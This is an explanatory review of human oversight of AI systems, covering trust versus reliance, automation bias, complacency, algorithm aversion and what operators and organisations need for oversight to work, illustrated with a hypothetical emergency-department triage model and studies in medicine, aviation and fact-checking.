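# Human oversight of AI systems: over-trust, operator monitoring and the role of organisations

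## What trust, reliance and oversight mean

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person watches what the system produces or does and has the power to accept it, correct it or stop it. Hospitals, airlines, armies and software firms all depend on some form of it. Researchers who study how people work with machines have known for decades that this oversight can fail because people often follow a machine that is wrong and sometimes overrule one that is right.

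In an invented emergency department, software reads each arriving patient's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and temperature and gives an urgency score from 1 (see now) to 5 (can wait). The software is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data, here the records of past visits, rather than from rules someone wrote. It also raises an alarm when it finds signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A triage nurse sees the score and can change it, which makes her the operator.

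Her trust is her belief that the system will do its task well. Her reliance is whether she follows, checks or rejects the score. She over-trusts the system if she thinks better of it than its record on her patients warrants, and under-trusts it if she thinks worse of it. High trust in a system that is nearly always right is not over-trust. The supplier may tell her the system's success conditions, which are the kinds of patient and setting in which it performs well (adults but not infants, for example). The screen may also show a confidence signal, such as "80% sure". That signal is well calibrated if about 80 of every 100 scores with that label are right.

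### Trust and reliance

At three in the morning, with thirty people in the waiting room, the nurse follows scores that she would have checked at noon. She relies on them more, although her trust in them has not changed. A month later, a friend tells her about a bad miss at another hospital. She then trusts the scores less but relies on them as much as before, because department protocol still sorts patients by score.

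The distinction is older than today's AI. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that researchers still cite for its definitions, Lee and See (2004) described trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which in turn shapes an intention, but the person acts on the intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

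Recent measurements suggest that trust and reliance are linked, but only loosely. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of people checking facts with AI help, found a correlation of r = 0.425 between trusting the system and following its advice, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed it. Participants who trusted the system more also tended to use the underlying evidence less (r = −0.29). This second correlation is more worrying for oversight, because operators find out that the system is wrong by looking at the evidence.

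Pal, Duddu and colleagues (*Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, 2026) interviewed eight graduate students who considered teaching staff more reliable than AI but used AI anyway, because it was available at night and nobody would judge them. One said, "I use it way more than I probably should." The interviews show how people can come to rely on a source they consider less reliable, but eight are too few to show how common this is.

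*Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reported that use of AI tools among the site's survey respondents rose from 62% in 2024 to 79% in 2025. Trust in the tools' accuracy fell from 40% to 29% over the same period, according to Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). The fall is probably overstated, because the 2025 survey added a neutral answer, and Our World in Data points out that respondents choose whether to take part. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) then reported that 87% had some level of trust, but the answer options had changed again. The most common answer, at 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which describes reliance more than trust.

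Someone judging an existing oversight arrangement therefore needs both questionnaires, which measure trust, and records of what operators accepted and changed, which measure reliance. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of the research, noted that the two measures disagreed in several studies. Records also have gaps. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chatbot conversations show what users typed next but little of what they believed or later decided.

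A high rate of agreement says little either. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that reliance is appropriate only when people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Suppose that the triage model is wrong about 50 patients in every 1,000. A nurse who accepts every score is right 950 times and has supervised nothing. Her detection rate, the share of the system's errors that she corrects, is zero. A colleague with a detection rate of 60% corrects 30 of the 50. But that colleague also has a false override rate, the share of the system's correct scores that she changes to wrong ones. If it goes much above 3%, she spoils more than 30 of the 950 correct scores, and the department would have made fewer mistakes with nobody watching. (This counts all mistakes as equal, which no nurse would do. Sending a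 heart attack to the waiting room is far worse than seeing a sprained ankle early.)

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley divided the ways people deal with automation into four categories. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch the automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads the operator to monitor it poorly or make bad decisions. The term does not imply bad intent. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

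Disuse means neglecting automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. Parasuraman and Riley blamed designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is. If 10 of every 1,000 arriving patients have sepsis, and an alarm catches 9 of them but also sounds for 10% of the other 990, it produces 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. Eleven in twelve alarms are false, so a busy nurse soon stops responding to them. It is hard to call this simple under-trust, because she is right that any single alarm is probably false. But by ignoring the alarms, she also misses the 9 patients they correctly identified.

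Designers and managers, rather than operators, commit abuse, the last of the four. It occurs when designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for how it affects human performance. For example, the hospital buys the triage model, cuts the shift from three nurses to one, and leaves the remaining nurse with whatever the software cannot do and a button for overruling it. Parasuraman and Riley warned that this kind of abuse encourages both misuse and disuse, so an investigator who finds either one in an operator should look at the design of the job.

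Lee and See treated misuse and disuse partly as a problem of matching trust to what the system can do. Suppose that the model's accuracy drops from 97% to 75% after the hospital changes its blood-pressure monitors, and the nurse's trust barely changes. Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution, because a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. Trust also needs to be specific to the function and the situation, because an operator whose average trust is about right can still be wrong about most of the cases that matter. The nurse may have good reason to trust the urgency score but little reason to trust the sepsis alarm, or good reason to trust both until the laboratory feed goes down.

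They also wrote that trust rests on performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why it was built). Trust based on only one of these tends to be volatile.

### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. It can cause errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice. For example, a model gives a grey, sweating man with jaw pain a low-urgency score of 4, and the nurse sends him to the waiting room although she can see the state he is in. It can also cause errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as when no sepsis alarm goes off for a feverish, confused woman and the nurse does not look at the falling blood pressure on her chart.

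In both cases, contrary evidence was available. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, treat this as part of the concept. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction when the instruments contradict it may show automation bias, but a pilot with no contrary evidence does not. They distinguish a weak form, in which the operator never consults the evidence, from a strong form, in which she knows of it and defers to the machine anyway. The nurse shows the weak form when she leaves the chart unread and the strong form with the grey-faced man. The distinction is useful in practice because a better screen might have helped her with the chart, but she already had all the evidence she needed about the man.

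They would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. That seems right when assigning blame. The distinction changes little for the person fixing the arrangement, because the patient is in the waiting room either way, but it does show where the fix is needed.

Complacency is reduced checking of a system that has usually been right. In 2016 Tesla's then president tried out Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, while busy with emails and calls. He wrote in an email, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits" (quoted in Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Complacency overlaps with the weak form of automation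 bias, and it is often impossible to tell them apart from a single incident.

A trusting disposition is different from complacency, so screening out trusting applicants would be a poor way to staff a control room. Lee and See report that, in a 1993 experiment with automation of constant reliability, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%.

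### What operators do

The word "oversight" covers several jobs, and the triage nurse may hold more than one of them in a single shift.

A nurse who reads the urgency score and then sets the patient's priority herself is deciding with advice. Most of what Raees and Papangelis reviewed resembles this task, but 20 of their 22 experiments used novices, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to a nurse with fifteen years' experience.

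If the software drafts an order for blood tests and waits for her to click, she is approving each action. Office workers now do the same with AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, when they have to confirm an email or a file change before the agent goes ahead. Both jobs expose her mainly to errors of commission, and approval more so, because the proposed action is already filled in and she can click before she has thought it through.

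Watching and intervening means letting the software act by itself and stepping in only if something looks wrong. Drivers with assistance systems do this, as do people who let an agent run. The typical failure is omission, which means not stepping in when they should. The job is harder than it sounds, and this difficulty is the starting point of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the ironies of automation.

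Finally, a senior nurse may audit a sample of last month's scores. The nurse has more time and knows the patients' outcomes, but the audit comes too late to change the care those patients received.

AI agents are shifting people's role towards approving and watching the agents' work. In a small Stack Overflow poll in April 2026, 59% of the developers said they used agents, compared with 31% in its 2025 survey.

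### The system around the model

Two hospitals might use the same triage model in different conditions. In the first, the nurse sees the vital signs on the same screen as the score, can change a score with one click, and hears each week about the patients the model got wrong. In the second, the nurse covers the desk alone, has to look up the vital signs in a different program, and must write a justification for every change. The second hospital also treats many children, whom the training data hardly included, so the model will make more errors there. The first nurse will probably catch a good share of the model's errors, and the second only a few.

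Safety is a property of the whole sociotechnical system, which consists of the model and its interface, operators, managers, procedures, suppliers and regulators, so it is incomplete to say only that the model is safe. Kahn and colleagues argue this using two American air-defence systems, both of which had accidents. In their account, the Army ran its Patriot missiles with a bias towards the machine and the Navy ran its AEGIS system with a bias towards the human, because the two services differed in training, doctrine and procedure.

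Whole organisations can also over-trust a system. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software, which did not use AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run its local branches. Those who relied on the figures found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was faulty, despite substantial evidence of the fault. More attentive operators would not have helped much, because the failure was management's.

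### Why learned systems are harder to supervise

Much of this vocabulary comes from autopilots and process controllers, and it carries over imperfectly to learned systems. An older triage program might contain the rule that blood pressure below a set value means a score of 2. The nurse can read that rule and work out that it will misjudge a healthy athlete whose pressure is always low. The learned model has no such rule for her to read, because its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted in training. Even its makers cannot list the cases in which it will fail. In Lee and See's terms, she can base little of her trust on process and has to base it on performance instead, and they expect such trust to be fragile.

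The model's errors are also irregular. It may score a hundred cases of chest pain correctly and fail on the next, which looks the same to her. Wrong outputs often resemble right ones. In a 2025 Stack Overflow survey, developers' most common frustration with AI tools, reported by 45%, was solutions that are almost right. An operator can learn to watch for fog if a machine always fails in it, but it is much less clear what she should watch for when the errors follow no obvious pattern.

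The difference is one of degree. Flight-deck automation was already so complicated in 2004 that Lee and See argued people need trust because complete understanding is impractical.

Updates make things worse. If the supplier retrains the triage model over a weekend, what the nurse has learned about its weak spots may be out of date on Monday, even if the screen looks the same. Software updates already change cars after they are sold. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles because the controls on its Autosteer function might not prevent drivers from misusing it. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that added more prominent alerts and extra checks. According to Kahn and colleagues, drivers got no training with it, only a written summary they could skip.

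## How people come to trust a system too much or too little

The triage nurse does not know exactly how often the software errs on her patients. Her trust comes from scores that turned out right, a bad miss that a friend described, and the authority that anything on a hospital screen carries. How much she relies on the system also depends on how long it would take to check. Most of these factors can lead her to follow it too readily, and some can lead her to ignore it.

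### A run of correct outputs

An operator who keeps finding the system right has less and less reason to check it. *Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka in the late 1990s, compared people doing the same monitoring task with and without an automated aid. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights each. They steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. For half the students, a program announced these events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six more. The students knew that the program could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

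Students with the program missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the program also followed 65% of its six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on their screen. One student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses in 100 against 83.7, so a manager who looked only at the average would have called the program a success.

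General inattention cannot explain the missed events, because both groups faced the same ones. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported Skitka's explanations, which include saving effort and social loafing, the tendency to try less hard when others share the job. The students' own answers fit these explanations. The more a student agreed that the program had taken over responsibility for the task, the more wrong instructions that student followed (r = 0.66), though someone who has just followed a program might well say afterwards that it was responsible. In a second experiment with 144 students, pairs did no better than people working alone.

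Eye-tracking has since recorded the loss of attention directly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade-press report, describes a study of radiologists reading breast X-rays with AI help. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancer less often and for less time, so part of the fall in sensitivity arose before they had made any judgement about the cancer.

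### Advice as a starting point

Advice can also distort the judgement of an operator who does look. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen, even a poor one. Researchers often measure its strength as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

If a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in an image are tumour cells, then sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, she has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

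Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. In a statistical model of the final answers, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The experts therefore moved about halfway towards the AI, whereas people typically move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is independent and roughly as good as you are, but this AI was accurate on only about half of the images. The experts gave the AI's estimate less weight when it was poor, but still moved towards it.

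The study's best-known figure is an automation bias rate of 7%. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI help (7%), an expert who had been right alone changed to the wrong side, matching the AI's error, while in 29 an expert who had been wrong alone changed to the right side, matching the AI's correct estimate. By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though it reduced the experts' average error.

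The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate among wrong suggestions must be higher. However, the experts never repeated the task without AI. Pathologists' estimates of tumour share vary widely, so some of the 38 estimates might have become wrong on a second look anyway. The experts were also more confident in their answers with AI help (3.64 against 3.30 on a five-point scale), and those who were more confident relied on it more, so an operator's confidence is poor evidence that she has checked the AI's suggestion.

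An earlier experiment found far larger effects. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a BI-RADS category supposedly suggested by an AI. BI-RADS is the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
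|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably contributed by giving the radiologists a reason to believe the rest. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious a breast looked, but experience does not protect people from every error. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

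These figures show how a wrong suggestion affects a reader, but they are little help in estimating how often patients are harmed. Twelve errors in 40 is a high rate for a screening tool. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 (Sánchez, 2026). In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs.

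Seeing the results of one's decisions ought to correct a bad anchor. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, with 223 physicians in two experiments. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, decided whether to give each one a drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered. Labels attributed to an AI marked half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as hardly sensitive, but the labels were meaningless.

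In the experiment with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was therefore 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and rated the drug at 69.5 for them. They treated 56% of the others and rated it at 51. In the experiment with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless and the correct rating was zero. Physicians still treated 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated the drug at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively.

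They may not have learned because they left so few patients untreated. A physician who treats 89% of 30 patients leaves about three untreated, too few to learn much about what happens without the drug. By following the label, she fails to collect the evidence against it. The triage nurse has the same problem if she sends low-urgency patients to the waiting room and never hears what happened to them.

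The AI labels caused only part of the mistake. People tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients recover anyway, so the effect of the labels in the experiment with the useless drug is the difference of about 20 points between the two groups. The physicians also had no other information about the patients and no warning that the labels might be wrong.

### Authority and fluent wording

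People may give advice extra weight because a machine produced it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players saw a stranger's record and decided whether to cooperate with them. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended it. Advice attributed to a human expert had no significant effect.

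In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) looked for the same effect in professionals doing familiar work. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise with five answers, each already marked right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved an 8 in the harsh version and a 2 in the lenient version, so the proposed grade was always three points off. About half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the grade, and the rest read that an AI had.

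When teachers were told that a colleague had proposed the harsh grade, their own marks ended up 1.39 points from the fair one on average. The AI label added 0.3 points, or 22%, to that gap after adjustment for differences between teachers. The label made no significant difference for the lenient grade. The extra deference to AI was therefore small and limited to the harsh grade, and teachers would probably have let most of the same error stand if it had come from a colleague.

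Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to the teachers' belief in the AI's ability. This is hard to accept as it stands, because teachers rated the human grader as more able in both versions, though by a smaller margin when the grade was harsh. Teachers may see strictness as a sign of competence in an AI, but they gave their ratings after setting their marks, so the study cannot establish the cause.

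Fluent wording may work in much the same way, though the evidence is less direct. A clear, confident explanation is some sign that a person knows the subject. A language model can write equally polished text when it is wrong, so readers lose that clue and have no easy substitute. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians with training in AI literacy, but the result does not show whether the wording was to blame. A cleaner test would give people the same wrong advice in polished and in clumsy prose.

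### Time pressure

Checking an AI's answer takes time, which is harder to spare when patients are waiting. Rosbach and colleagues gave experts a ten-second countdown for half of their estimates. The AI turned a right answer into a wrong one 19 times in 280 both with and without the countdown. But when experts were misled, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. The weight they gave to the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 to 0.48.

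The finding of a higher weight is firmer than the finding about the size of the errors, which rests on only 19 cases in each condition. In some earlier studies, people under time pressure relied more on automation, and in others they relied on it less. A countdown is also a crude imitation of a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients still waiting.

### Rejection after a visible error

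Algorithm aversion, which Dietvorst and colleagues documented in 2015, is the tendency to discount or avoid an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when the algorithm performs better than people. If the triage nurse has followed up 200 scores and found ten of them wrong, one more error raises the observed error rate from 5.0% to about 5.5%, which should hardly change her opinion of the system. But if that error was in the score for the grey-faced man with the heart attack, it will probably change her opinion a great deal.

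Her reaction can be rational. A mistake that no nurse would make is evidence of what the system cannot recognise, and it may make more mistakes of that kind. Her reaction becomes a problem when she also stops using the score for sprained ankles, where its record is excellent.

People who lose trust in a system can also regain too much of it. In a 2002 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, people who learned why an automated aid might err trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

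People also underuse good advice even when they haven't seen it fail. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants moved less towards the AI's predictions than the evidence justified. In an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, one of the researchers explained that people might underestimate the AI's accuracy or overestimate the accuracy of their own information. Overconfidence in their own information explained most of the shortfall. Showing people their own error rates might therefore help more than advertising the AI's accuracy.

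The same participants made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. So they gave the AI too little weight in their answers but also let it replace some of their own work. A researcher who measured only one of these would have found either under-reliance or over-reliance, but not both.

In a study by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they knew themselves. If the radiologist's judgement and the AI's prediction are both based on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent observations. On average, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

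People who get poor results with a good system do not necessarily distrust it. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for physicians without it and 92% for the model alone. The physicians with access may have doubted the model's answers or asked it the wrong questions.

### Excess alarms and poor fit with the work

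Frequent false alarms can lead an operator to ignore a sepsis alarm, but they can also impair the work of a conscientious colleague who answers every one. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, studied an older kind of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Its makers wanted it to catch more cancers, but greater sensitivity usually brings more false marks. Radiologists want to work out why each mark is there, which takes time and concentration, so they may search the rest of the image less thoroughly and miss a cancer, even if they recognise every false mark as false.

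A tool can also go unused because it does not fit the working day. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) gave British general practices stethoscopes with AI software for detecting heart failure and two other heart conditions. They compared 96 practices that had the device with 109 that did not. After 12 months, both groups had detected heart failure at about the same rate (ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

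The 972 clinicians who used the device recorded 12,725 examinations with it, or about 13 each. That is roughly one a month, which is very little for a stethoscope. Detection of all three conditions was higher when clinicians used the device, but they may have used it mainly when they already suspected heart disease.

The TRICORDER protocol left use of the device to each clinician's discretion, so distrust is only one possible reason for not using it. A doctor who thinks it accurate may still not use it because it needs charging, the appointment is too short, or the doctor doesn't want to start a round of further tests. All of these explanations, including distrust, are guesses. The reason matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because better evidence of accuracy would persuade a doctor who doubts the device but would not lengthen an appointment.

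### Is automation bias over-trust?

Parasuraman and Manzey hold that automation bias and complacency both come from over-trust. Jovchevski and colleagues list Romeo and Conti (2025) among the later researchers who see over-trust as a main cause. Skitka and Mosier instead saw following the machine as a mental shortcut that replaces the work of finding and weighing information. In their view, people can take this shortcut without placing special trust in the machine.

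Over-trust does not easily explain the behaviour of Skitka's students. The program announced events correctly 94% of the time, but the students estimated about 81%. On average they under-trusted it, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Similarly, according to Aviation Today, virtually all the pilots in a flight simulator shut down an engine because of a false fire message, then stated in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

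Later studies found similar results. Alberdi and colleagues found automation bias even though users said they mistrusted the mammography software. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability did not predict how often they gave the drug.

Beliefs still matter. Students who thought the program gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (r = −0.44). A mental shortcut also doesn't easily explain the behaviour of Klingbeil's players, who acted against a judgement they had already made themselves.

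Jovchevski and colleagues reserve the term deference for such cases, in which a person treats the machine's judgement as more authoritative than her own simply because it comes from the machine. They accept that deference can be rational when a system clearly outperforms people on something people cannot check. They consider the objection that an unsure expert who yields to a usually reliable system may also be deferring rationally. They answer with the example of a loan officer who thinks an applicant is creditworthy but is not confident. The officer knows that the scoring system had little data on people with irregular incomes, such as this applicant, but follows its high-risk label anyway. His low confidence does not excuse him, because he has a specific reason to doubt the system in this case.

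The example is persuasive, but their use of the pathology study is less so. They count the 38 correct answers that experts gave up as over-trust. In another 29 cases, experts also switched to the AI's answer, and it was correct. If the experts could not tell the two groups of cases apart at the time, they did the same thing in both, and only the outcome makes the first group look like bias. Showing over-trust would require knowing what reasons each expert had to doubt the AI when they switched.

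People sometimes defer to a system without trusting it. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment software especially reliable but still preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the nurse is saving effort, the hospital should make checking quicker or give her a stronger reason to do it. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable only for steering. If the nurse thinks too well of the system, she needs more accurate information about its record. If she has read the chart and defers anyway, Jovchevski and colleagues propose prompts that make her examine her reasons, and warnings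 that a particular output may be unreliable. If she defers because the hospital questions every change she makes, the hospital should focus on changing that rule.

Alberdi and colleagues warn that the word "over-reliance" leads managers to choose training by default, when training addresses only some of the causes. Skitka's experiment with 144 students supports them in part. Telling students that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each one on the screen. Teaching them about errors of omission and commission reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of unannounced events they missed. Knowing about the bias apparently helped them to doubt instructions, but not to keep watching the gauges when no instruction came.

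## Deciding what the operator is there to do

If a hospital promises to keep "a human in the loop" whenever its triage software scores a patient, the nurse knows that she must be present but not what she should do. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that policymakers who require a person rarely say what that person should accomplish, so nobody can tell later whether adding one improved anything. They list nine possible reasons for the requirement, and several have little to do with accuracy, such as slowing the process down or preserving a job.

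### Five purposes

Organisations usually want one or more of five things from the operator supervising a machine-learning system, and each places different demands on the operator.

| Purpose | Information needed | Time needed | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch single errors | The evidence behind each output | Enough to check before the output takes effect | To change that output |
| Notice that the whole system has degraded | Error rates and outcomes over many cases | Regular hours away from live cases | To suspend the system or call in the supplier |
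| Supply missing context | Facts that the system never received | Enough to collect them, for example by talking to the patient | To depart from the output without proving a software fault |
| Make value judgements | A stated standard and the interests at stake | Enough to deliberate | To apply the standard even when it costs the employer money |
| Carry responsibility | Whatever the decision itself requires | Enough to reach a decision of one's own | To refuse |

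Most people use "oversight" to mean catching individual errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, 93% of its accusations were wrong when nobody reviewed them, and 44% when somebody did. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the gap does not measure the effect of review, but 44% is still a very high error rate for a process that includes human review.

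Operators also need to look at the right evidence. In an experiment described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. Operators need enough time as well. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing how long a competent reviewer needs with how long she has before the action takes effect. If she has too little time, the action should not go into an approval queue.

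Noticing that the whole system has degraded is a different job, and front-line staff are badly placed to do it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI also classified each one. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Afterwards, only six participants reported noticing a decline. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the number rose to 18.

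Real degradation is usually subtler. If the triage model's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, a nurse who sees 40 patients in a shift can expect four errors instead of two. Chance often produces differences of that size, and she would see this one only if she recognised every error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides oversight into layers. In the real-time layer, an operator corrects single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers or safety officers monitor figures from many cases and can retrain or redesign the system. A compliance layer enforces rules and contracts. The nurse can report a strange score to the systemic layer, but someone there has to track errors across many cases to detect a change in the error rate.

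Operators can supply missing context only if they know something that the system does not. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) treats the overlap between what the human and the AI know as central to whether working together helps or harms. A nurse adds much more information by noticing that a patient is grey and sweating than by rereading the pulse and blood pressure that the model has already used. Operators must also be free to act on what they know. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes Polish job centres where an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could officially change a job seeker's group, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

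Value judgements need a standard chosen beforehand. The EDPS reports field experiments by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals followed fair AI recommendations no more often than unfair ones and tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A manager who wants operators to correct unfairness has to say what counts as unfair and accept that correcting it can go against the company's interests.

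An organisation may also want an operator so that someone carries responsibility. This purpose is the easiest to meet on paper, because the organisation only has to name someone. In 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with another ship and ten sailors died. According to Crootof and colleagues, a confusing steering display had kept the crew from realising which station controlled the ship. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then spent nearly half a billion dollars on a modified version of the same navigation system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against scapegoating the human in the loop, because these arrangements often fail for reasons outside that person's control. The law has its own rules about who is liable, but patients are no safer when the person who signs off on a decision could not have refused it.

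Several people can share the five jobs, but each job needs someone responsible for it. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles in a hiring system, they found two official overseers, each of whom might leave the work to the other.

### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues suggest two ways to define successful oversight. Either the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person would without AI. An arrangement can meet one of these definitions without meeting the other.

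In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. The pair met the second standard because the advice helped the people, but failed the first because the people's changes made the AI's answers worse. When the same researchers used bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%, which meets both standards.

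The heart sound results show the opposite conflict. When the AI was 90% accurate, physicians using it scored 81%, below the AI. When the AI was always wrong, they scored 58%, far above the AI's 0% but below what physicians scored unaided. Only half the participants gave an unaided answer first, so that last comparison rests on 24 people. A hospital using only the first standard would have rated its physicians' performance highest on the recordings where they made the most mistakes.

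The standard depends on what the hospital would do otherwise. If it would let the software sort patients by itself, the nurse has to improve on the software. If it would go back to nurses working unaided, the nurse and software together must at least match them. When the nurse is there to protect against malfunction, the pair should be compared with unaided nurses while the system is malfunctioning, since average results from normal months reveal little about how the pair performs then. Gaube and colleagues also describe a more demanding aim, synergy, in which the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone.

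The best-known evidence on synergy is now partly historical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the source of the hotel and bird figures, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

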